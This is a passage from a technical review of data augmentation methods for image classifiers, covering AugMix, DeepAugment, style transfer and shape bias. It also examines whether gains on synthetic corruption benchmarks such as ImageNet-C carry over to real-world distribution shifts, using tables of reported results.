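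AutoAugment's search reward depends only on clean accuracy, but the method still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86% in tests by Yin and colleagues. They had removed the brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark contains both corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
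| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 71 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 86 |

AutoAugment beat standard training on every corruption except pixelation, and it avoided the losses on fog and contrast that came with noise training. But some of the remaining operations were related to the test corruptions. According to Cubuk and colleagues, the search on CIFAR-10 most often picks Equalize, AutoContrast, Color and Brightness. Equalize and AutoContrast both spread an image's pixel values over a wider range, so the network probably still trained on images with altered contrast. The large gain on impulse noise may have a similar cause, because AutoAugment can also solarise images (invert their bright pixels), which brings them closer to impulse noise.

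### AugMix

AutoAugment's final policy is a fixed list, while AugMix draws a new combination of operations for every image and needs no search. Hendrycks and colleagues build each altered image in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the image *x* and apply a chain of one to three random operations to each, with random strengths.
2. Draw three random weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, and average the copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
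3. Draw a random number *m* between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original image.

The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains adds variety but keeps the result close to the original.

AugMix also changes the loss. The network processes the clean image and two different AugMix versions of it, which gives three sets of class probabilities, *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If *M* is their average, the loss is

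$$L(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\Vert\,M)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. Without λ, this term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three outputs agree. If the three outputs assigned probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50% to the correct one of two classes, the divergence would be 0.068. The label *y* appears only in the loss for the clean image, so the altered images influence training only through the consistency term.

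Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different parts of the method to separate the effects of the augmentations and the loss. The table gives error rates in percent. None of the augmentation methods in it use operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| AutoAugment | 23.9 | 49.6 |
| Random operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
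| Random operations, consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Random operations, mixing | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Random operations, mixing, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The augmentations account for most of AugMix's improvement. Random operations with mixing, without the consistency loss, achieved 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 of the 17.4 points gained on CIFAR-100-C.

More variety in the choice of operations doesn't reliably give more robustness. Random operations beat AutoAugment's tuned policy by about seven points on CIFAR-10-C, which seems to favour variety, but AutoAugment did better on ImageNet. The mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 there was 80.6 with standard training, 76.1 with random operations, 72.7 with AutoAugment and 68.4 with AugMix.

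AugMix uses the same operations as the random method but adds mixing and a consistency loss. On ImageNet, its Corruption Error was lower by 17 points on contrast, 16 on motion blur and 15 on zoom blur, but by an average of only 5.5 on the other twelve corruptions. Averaging shifted copies of a picture blurs it, and averaging different versions of a picture usually lowers its contrast, so mixing may have roughly imitated corruptions that the designers deliberately left out. The consistency loss could explain part of the difference, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour these three corruptions.

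### Distorting images with neural networks

DeepAugment distorts images with a damaged neural network instead of a list of simple operations. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used two image-to-image networks, one that compresses and restores images and another, EDSR, that increases their resolution. Normally, both return a picture much like the one they were given. DeepAugment randomly disturbs their weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign, and saves the distorted output. The classifier then trains on the clean images and both distorted sets.

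Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 percentage points. The image-to-image network doesn't need training, since an untrained variant called Noise2Net also produced useful augmentations. Each block in Noise2Net turns its input *x* into *x* + ε*f*(*x*), where *f* has random weights and ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75.

Random damage may rarely produce the distortions that a classifier finds hardest. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, therefore search for them. Their method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, changes the weights φ of an image-to-image network *c* by a small amount δ that raises the classifier's loss:

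$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

The limit ν is relative to the size of each layer's weights and keeps the picture recognisable. *AugMax* (2021), a related method, chooses adversarial combinations of AugMix's random operations.

Calian and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the error rate in percent on CIFAR-10-C and the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where they used small 128 by 128 pixel images.

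| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.4 | 82.4 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 73.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 70.1 |
| AdA with EDSR | 15.5 | 79.6 |
| AdA with four image networks | 18.5 | 75.0 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA with EDSR | 7.8 | 64.3 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA with four image networks | 11.7 | 62.9 |

The best result on each benchmark came from combining all three methods. However, using four image networks in AdA instead of one improved results on ImageNet-C but worsened them on CIFAR-10-C. Calian and colleagues suspect the CIFAR-10-C results worsened because two of the networks blur images, which badly damages pictures only 32 pixels wide. A wider mix can therefore be worse if some of its augmentations destroy too much of the image.

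### Does style transfer work by teaching shape?

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, usually a painting. In a common version, a pretrained network turns both pictures into features. The program then replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the photograph's features *c* with those of the painting's features *s*:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

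A decoder turns the result back into a picture. A cat keeps its outline, but its fur may now consist of brush strokes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding such images lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 73.3, but raised the error on clean images from 23.9% to 27.2%. Combining style transfer with AugMix lowered the mean corruption error to 64.9.

Geirhos and colleagues, who built a stylised version of ImageNet in 2019, attributed the benefit to a shift from texture to shape. Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture, which noise and blur easily damage. Random painting styles make texture useless for telling classes apart, so a network trained on stylised images has to rely on shape, which survives most corruptions.

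If the explanation is right, any training that makes a network rely more on shape should also make it more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this with edge maps, which reduce a photograph to black-and-white outlines. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first on edge maps or stylised images and then on these together with ordinary photographs. They measured reliance on shape with 400 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The standard network classified 63 of these by shape, the style-trained network 144 and the edge-trained network 155. Yet only style training consistently improved robustness to corruptions.

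Mummadi and colleagues also applied painting styles to the edge maps. Models trained on these images relied most on shape. Blending the images equally with the original photographs gave the best robustness to corruptions, although it brought back the texture and greatly reduced the reliance on shape. They conclude that the robustness comes from varying the style of images that stay close to natural ones. AugMix has a similar effect when it blends augmented images with the original.

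Edge maps may be too crude to settle the question. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, object that outlines convey little about the shape of a partly hidden object and that the earlier tests covered few kinds of distortion. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations on a 100-class version of ImageNet, then tested the networks on 17 kinds of altered images. Their measure of reliance on shape was

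$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{correct shapes}}{\text{correct shapes}+\text{correct textures}}$$

Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noise, blur and similar degradations. The comparison can't isolate the effect of shape bias, because each network also trained on different images. But it does contradict the idea that relying on shape helps against corruptions in general, as does the negligible gain in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*. The shape explanation is more plausible for changes of style, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites DeepAugment's gains on artistic renditions as support for it.

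In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and used stylised or corrupted images to adjust only the scaling and shifting parameters of its normalisation layers. This considerably increased shape bias or corruption robustness, which suggests that networks already learn robust features from ordinary photographs but give them little weight.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

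Recent methods mostly combine older ones or use more unusual images. PixMix, for example, blends training images with fractals and with patterns generated by another network.

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* adds images generated by a diffusion model to the training set, applies style transfer to some of the real and synthetic images, and also uses TrivialAugment. After 600 epochs, a Wide ResNet trained this way, with Random Erasing and noise added, reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.8% for NoisyMix. After 300 epochs, both methods reached about 92.4%, while TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise alone reached 91.7%. CIFAR-10-C leaves little room for improvement, but on the harder TinyImageNet-C the new method reached 50.2% and NoisyMix 41.3%.

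The next table gives the accuracy on corrupted images, in percent, for different parts of the method.

| Added to flips and crops | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic images | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, style transfer alone added 13 points and TrivialAugment alone added 17, but together they added only 21. The two methods probably protect against many of the same corruptions, and accuracy was also approaching the 82% that these networks reached on clean images.

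Adding Mixup and CutMix to the three methods lowered accuracy on all three corruption benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. AugMix's consistency loss requires three times as many images per training step, yet it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and lowered it by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues also found in 2019 that applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Their explanation is that too much mixing can make an image look like a different class.

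On CIFAR-100, repainting 40% to 50% of the synthetic images gave the best accuracy and robustness, even though it made the images less realistic. It raised their Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how much the features of synthetic images differ from those of real ones, from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1.

For ImageNet, *Suppress and Diversify* gives recent scores on both the usual corruptions and the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-C̄. Lower corruption errors are better.

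| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern training recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Mixup and the modern recipe improved more on the unfamiliar corruptions than on the usual ones, unlike most of the methods that Mintun and colleagues tested. The recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation and raises clean accuracy by five points, so we can't attribute all of its improvement to augmentation.

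In the same comparison, a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, had the best ImageNet-C score, 50.7. It was trained with a modern training recipe and the paper's own method, which selects stable filters early in training and adds varied copies of them. A ResNeXt of similar size, trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, had already achieved a better score of 44.5 in 2020. Modern recipes have therefore not made dedicated augmentation unnecessary.

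### Variety or hidden overlap?

Calian and colleagues prove that an idealised version of DeepAugment makes no errors on future corruptions once it has unlimited data. The proof assumes that the training distortions cover every corruption that can occur and never change the correct label, so it gives no guarantee for corruptions outside that range. A wider mix of augmentations helps in this account because it makes full coverage more likely.

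They also checked how well the assumption holds for CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they adjusted the weights of DeepAugment's two image networks until a clean picture looked as much as possible like its corrupted version. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, EDSR averaged 0.91 and the compression network 0.84. Only brightness and snow were hard to imitate. DeepAugment can therefore approximate most of the benchmark's corruptions, even though its designers excluded the exact ones. However, an optimiser found these weights, and DeepAugment's random changes might rarely produce them. Mild corruptions also look much like the clean picture already, which raises the averages.

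Adding a specific augmentation can still help a method that already uses a varied mix. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* reports that adding wave patterns to AugMix cut the error by more than ten points on some severe noise and digital corruptions. Such a large gain would be less likely if AugMix had already taught models to tolerate corruptions in general.

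The best evidence for variety comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained networks on all available CIFAR-10 corruptions except one. Average accuracy on the 13 held-out corruptions was 91.9%, compared with 86.0% for AutoAugment and 76.4% for standard training. However, most held-out corruptions closely resembled one in the training set. For instance, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise. Elastic transformation has no such obvious counterpart, but accuracy on it still rose from 86% to 92%. Accuracy on brightness fell slightly, from 95% to 94%.

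Mintun and colleagues' results are also consistent with some general tolerance. Using only the AugMix transformations least similar to the corruptions made performance about five points worse. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ablation, AugMix without the consistency loss had improved performance by 13.8 points. If the two experiments are comparable, even the least similar transformations kept more than half of the benefit. But they came from the same nine operations as the rest, so some may still have resembled one of the corruptions.

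Augmentations that improve robustness to corruptions don't always help with other kinds of unseen images. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested networks trained with style transfer, AugMix, DeepAugment or adversarial noise on pictures of objects made with a diffusion model. All four methods improve scores on ImageNet-C, but on these pictures the networks were about as accurate as the baseline, or worse.

An experiment to separate variety from overlap would have to change one while holding the other fixed. Mintun and colleagues varied overlap by training on equal numbers of near and far transformations, and found that distance matters. An experiment on variety would instead use two, five or twenty kinds of operation, while keeping the number of training images and the distance from the test corruption to the nearest one constant. If the error on the test corruption kept falling as the number of kinds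 grew, variety itself would be protecting the network. If the error stayed the same, a wide mix would help because it is more likely to contain a close match. The result would be convincing only if it held for several measures of distance, since any one of them can misjudge how alike two corruptions are.

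## Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real-world shifts?

Robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to some real-world shifts, such as blurry photographs and paintings of familiar objects, but hardly to others, such as new photographs of ordinary scenes or shopfronts in another country. Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer to natural shifts, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

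### Little transfer across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 versions of synthetic corruptions and seven natural shifts. Developers had designed or trained 86 of the models specifically for robustness, many with augmentation. For each model, they calculated effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under a shift exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. If gains carried over, models with high effective robustness to corruptions would also have it on new photographs.

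On ImageNetV2, the correlation between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to the real-world shift was 0.24, so the first accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the second. On ObjectNet, the correlation was −0.01. It was higher on single frames from two video collections, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust.

Clean accuracy alone predicted the ImageNetV2 accuracy of standard models almost perfectly, and among the more accurate models, none exceeded its predicted accuracy by more than 2.1 points. Sampling error can easily weaken a correlation calculated over such small differences. But the small differences are also evidence against transfer, because methods with large gains on corruptions barely moved ImageNetV2 accuracy from what clean accuracy predicted.

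The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. The model with an effective robustness of 2.1 points was trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. But more images alone may not be enough. A network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, and shrinking the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness.

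A few corruptions might predict natural robustness even if the average over many does not, so Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlations for each corruption separately. The table shows a selection, based on the compressed image files of ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
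| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Brightness was the best single predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but part of this may come from extra compression in the image files. When the researchers changed the brightness in memory, without that compression, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

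A correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help with real-world shifts. Networks trained on altered brightness or on Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs. A network trained on altered colour saturation lost only one point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on small changes between neighbouring video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

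### Gains on renditions and blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues collected new test sets to study one kind of change at a time. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, so these images are a real shift for a network trained only on ImageNet. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs found on Flickr by searching for an object's name and the word "blurry".

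The table gives error rates in percent, some of them from the paper's supplement. The clean column covers the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R, and the synthetic column averages the four blurs in ImageNet-C. Every row except the last uses a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
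| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Pretraining on ten times the data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 percentage points, although neither method was designed to imitate the cartoons or embroidery it contains. Training on noise lowered the error by less than two points. A larger network without special augmentation did about as well as AugMix alone.

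The models ranked in a similar order on synthetic and real blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions. But the gains were smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur, so about a third of the gain carried over. For the larger network, the error fell by 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 on real blur, so nearly two thirds carried over, and the ratio was similar for pretraining. A developer who compared AugMix with pretraining only on synthetic blur would expect AugMix to be five points better, but the two were practically equal on real blur.

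These ratios are rough, because an error rate measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but they suggest that the augmentations partly adapted the networks to the way ImageNet-C's programs blur an image. AugMix's overlaid copies resemble a simulated motion blur more than a photograph of a badly focused, moving object in poor light.

### Shifts on which augmentation did not help

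Augmentation did little to protect against changes of place, viewpoint or framing. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on shopfronts in France. Without special augmentation, the error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting the training pictures doesn't reproduce those differences.

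The same dataset includes pictures from an older camera and from earlier years, but these shifts could show little about whether augmentation helps, because the ordinary network's error rose by only 1.4 points with the older camera and by about a point or less for earlier years.

A fourth dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, contains photographs of clothing that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the clothing is hidden. An ordinary network's mean average precision (higher is better) fell from 77.6 on familiar kinds of photographs to an average of 55.1 on unfamiliar kinds. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so the gap remained about the same. Even Random Erasing, which imitates hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden clothing only from 41.2 to 42.6.

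Results were similar on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Hendrycks and colleagues report 2.2% accuracy with standard training, 3.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 11.4% with pretraining on more data. The choice of photographs puts every ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, but the pretraining result shows that larger gains were possible.

### Why the two studies disagree

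The two groups mostly tested different shifts, and they disagree more about which shifts should count than about the results. The same augmentation can help on one natural shift and not on others. The clearest evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, who later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection. DeepAugment with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 points with a ResNet-50. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

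The gain on ImageNet-R remains after controlling for clean accuracy. The ResNet-50's effective robustness is 10.2 points, close to the 10.7 points in the table above, because the augmentation hardly changed clean accuracy. But the control matters elsewhere. On DeepFashion Remixed, better scores under the shift mostly came with better scores on familiar photographs. An earlier study of videos reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour corruptions and stability from frame to frame. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 after controlling for clean accuracy, although they also used more carefully checked videos.

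Similarity between the training distortions and the real shift explains more of the pattern. Blurry photographs resemble images that AugMix produces, but distorting photographs of American shopfronts does not produce anything like French ones. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, sharp photographs, so there is no distortion for a network to tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that most of the drop in accuracy comes from a statistical bias in how researchers selected the ImageNetV2 images, and that correcting for it leaves a drop of 3.6 points.

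The video results fit this explanation too. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one on the YTBB-Robust frames, and its effective robustness was 5.4 points. Training on Gaussian noise gained 4.0 points. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open, but these frames come from YouTube, which compresses its videos heavily. This evidence is limited because the test set has only 2,530 images, its classes match ImageNet's poorly, and the gains did not appear consistently on other natural shifts.

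Results on ImageNet-R are harder to explain by visible resemblance. By that account, style transfer should have helped most, but AugMix and DeepAugment helped about as much. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute all three gains to weaker reliance on texture. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that ImageNet-R also contains large changes of shape and perspective, so a gain on it can't be attributed to style alone. Neither group measured how close its augmented images were to naturally shifted images in a network's feature space. That would be a more direct test, and Mintun and colleagues did the equivalent for corruptions.

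The correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R also depends on which models the comparison includes. It was 0.35 across all models with extra data or a robustness method, but 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. ImageNet-C is therefore a fairly good guide for choosing between augmentation methods if the expected shift is a change of style, but a poor one for comparing an augmented network with one trained on more data.

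### Which corruptions predict natural robustness?

If similarity matters, a benchmark with more varied corruptions should predict natural robustness better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici tested this with 40 corruptions in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). They sorted the corruptions into six categories using their overlapping score, which measures transfer between two corruptions. Five categories roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed.

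They then assembled random benchmarks with different numbers of categories and corruptions, 1,000 of each kind. For 21 models, they correlated the drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. The table gives the average correlation over the five natural test sets.

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
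|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Among benchmarks with the same number of corruptions, those that covered more categories predicted natural robustness better, as did those that spread their corruptions evenly across categories. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions so that some categories had many more than others, the average correlation of the 12-corruption benchmarks fell from 0.740 to 0.680. Six varied corruptions predicted natural robustness slightly better than the 15 in ImageNet-C, several of which overlap strongly.

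These correlations look much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, and on ImageNetV2 the figure for ImageNet-C was 0.857. But Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, which is usually smaller for more accurate models. This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose three invented models lie exactly on the usual line for a natural shift and on another line for corruptions:

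| Clean accuracy | Accuracy under natural shift | Drop | Accuracy on corruptions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0 | 51.2 | 18.8 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| 80.0 | 64.2 | 15.8 | 47.2 | 32.8 |
| 90.0 | 80.2 | 9.8 | 66.8 | 23.2 |

The correlation between the two drops is above 0.99, although all three models have an effective robustness of zero under both shifts. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that clean accuracies were comparable, but their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data, so clean accuracy probably contributed to the correlations.

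The balanced benchmarks predicted robustness to renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A better than ImageNet-C did, but predicted robustness to ImageNetV2 less well (0.785 compared with 0.857). The paper leaves the ImageNetV2 result open, but performance on that test set depends almost entirely on clean accuracy, which may explain it. The best predictor would then be whichever benchmark follows clean accuracy most closely, and variety would bring no advantage. The advantage of variety on the other test sets is more convincing, but it is small, and another choice of 21 models could change it.

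### Training on several kinds of image

Networks can also learn from natural shifts directly, if the training data come from several sources. In domain generalisation, researchers train a network on a few domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on another, such as sketches. Many specialised methods are designed to find features that remain useful in every domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all training images. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, and the comparison required training 45,900 networks.

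Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods when every method used the same network, augmentation and search for settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles). They trained all networks on these datasets with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

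"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" attributes the strong results of ordinary training partly to augmentation and modern networks, but the comparison can't show how much augmentation contributed. All networks trained on photographs used it, and most of the earlier results on PACS came from smaller networks. On Rotated MNIST, where the domains are digits turned by different angles, ordinary training also beat the best published result, by 98.0% to 97.2%. It did so without augmentation, because rotating the training digits would have exposed the network to the shift being tested. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against the specialised methods of the time.

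Later methods have gained a little. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four DomainBed datasets. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training reached 59.8% and the best specialised method in the comparison 61.9%. Ordinary training with a newer network, a small vision transformer, also reached 61.9%. However, the transformer did worse than the ResNet-50 on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, at 42.0% compared with 47.2%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the DomainBed result as the reason for a similar standardised test of models that combine several kinds of input.

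### Real weather and rephotographed images

Recent studies have mostly tested whether a model's score on synthetic corruptions predicts its performance in real conditions. Such a link wouldn't establish that augmentation helps in those conditions, because a benchmark can rank ordinary models correctly yet overstate the gains from a particular training method, as synthetic blur did for AugMix.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in good conditions. The researchers compared their scores on the 15 usual corruptions, at severity three, with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.759 for the average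 over all corruptions, but it varied greatly between conditions:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, and synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well even though the two look different to people. A corruption's name and appearance therefore do not reliably indicate what it will predict.

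The evidence from Agnihotri and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers no longer need to photograph bad conditions. They did not control for accuracy in good conditions, and a better model tends to score higher on both the synthetic and the real test. Even without that control, the correlations of 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night are too low to base a decision about a self-driving car on.

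Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compared how well corruption scores and clean accuracy predict accuracy on rephotographed pictures. They tested 44 classifiers, including many trained on captioned web images, on pictures that had been printed or displayed on a screen and then photographed under many different conditions. They predicted the accuracy of each group of related models from the results of the other groups. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points under mild conditions, where the models averaged at least 40% accuracy.

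| Information used | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy only | 4.87 | 6.62 |
| Clean accuracy, corruption results and confidence | 2.69 | 3.03 |

Corruption tests therefore seem to add useful information about real conditions beyond clean accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the models' confidence on clean images, which was also included in the added information. The size of the benefit is uncertain too, with 95% intervals of 0.7 to 4.4 points for screens and 1.5 to 6.9 points for prints.

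Synthetic corruptions also helped predict which images a model would get wrong. Wei and colleagues ranked the images that a model classified correctly when clean by the average probability it gave the correct class under 18 synthetic conditions. The riskiest fifth contained 67% of the later failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when images were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean version. Under the most extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%, the corruption ranking was hardly better than chance.

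Rephotographed pictures are only a partial substitute for real scenes, since the original photograph stays the same and only the light, the camera and the display or print change. The capture process may also affect the results. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) examines this by comparing images from the print dataset with versions captured in four other ways.

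Average scores can also hide differences that matter in practice. *CNS-Bench* reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption changes with the corruption's strength, so the best model in light haze may not be the best in thick haze. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and generated images with simulated shifts became more accurate on a real shifted dataset, without a significant loss on ordinary ImageNet images.

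## Does it help to design the augmentation for the shift expected in use?

Generic distortions of American shopfronts did little to prepare networks for French ones. Developers who know what will differ in use can instead vary that during training, which is called targeted augmentation. It can help far more than generic augmentation. In one test in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023), networks looked for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Accuracy was 75.3% with the best generic augmentation and 90.5% with targeted augmentation, which randomly changed the colour of the tissue stain.

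### Which features to randomise

Gao and colleagues call each source of data, such as one hospital or one camera, a domain. They sort the features of an image by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label in new domains. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the four groups might look like this:

| | Much the same in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
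| Helps to predict the species | The animal's body | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Doesn't help | The direction the animal faces | The particular trees in view |

A wildlife camera stays in one place, so all its photographs have nearly the same background. If one camera mostly photographs elephants, a network can learn to associate the trees in that background with elephants. More photographs from the same camera won't correct this mistake, but photographs from many other cameras would.

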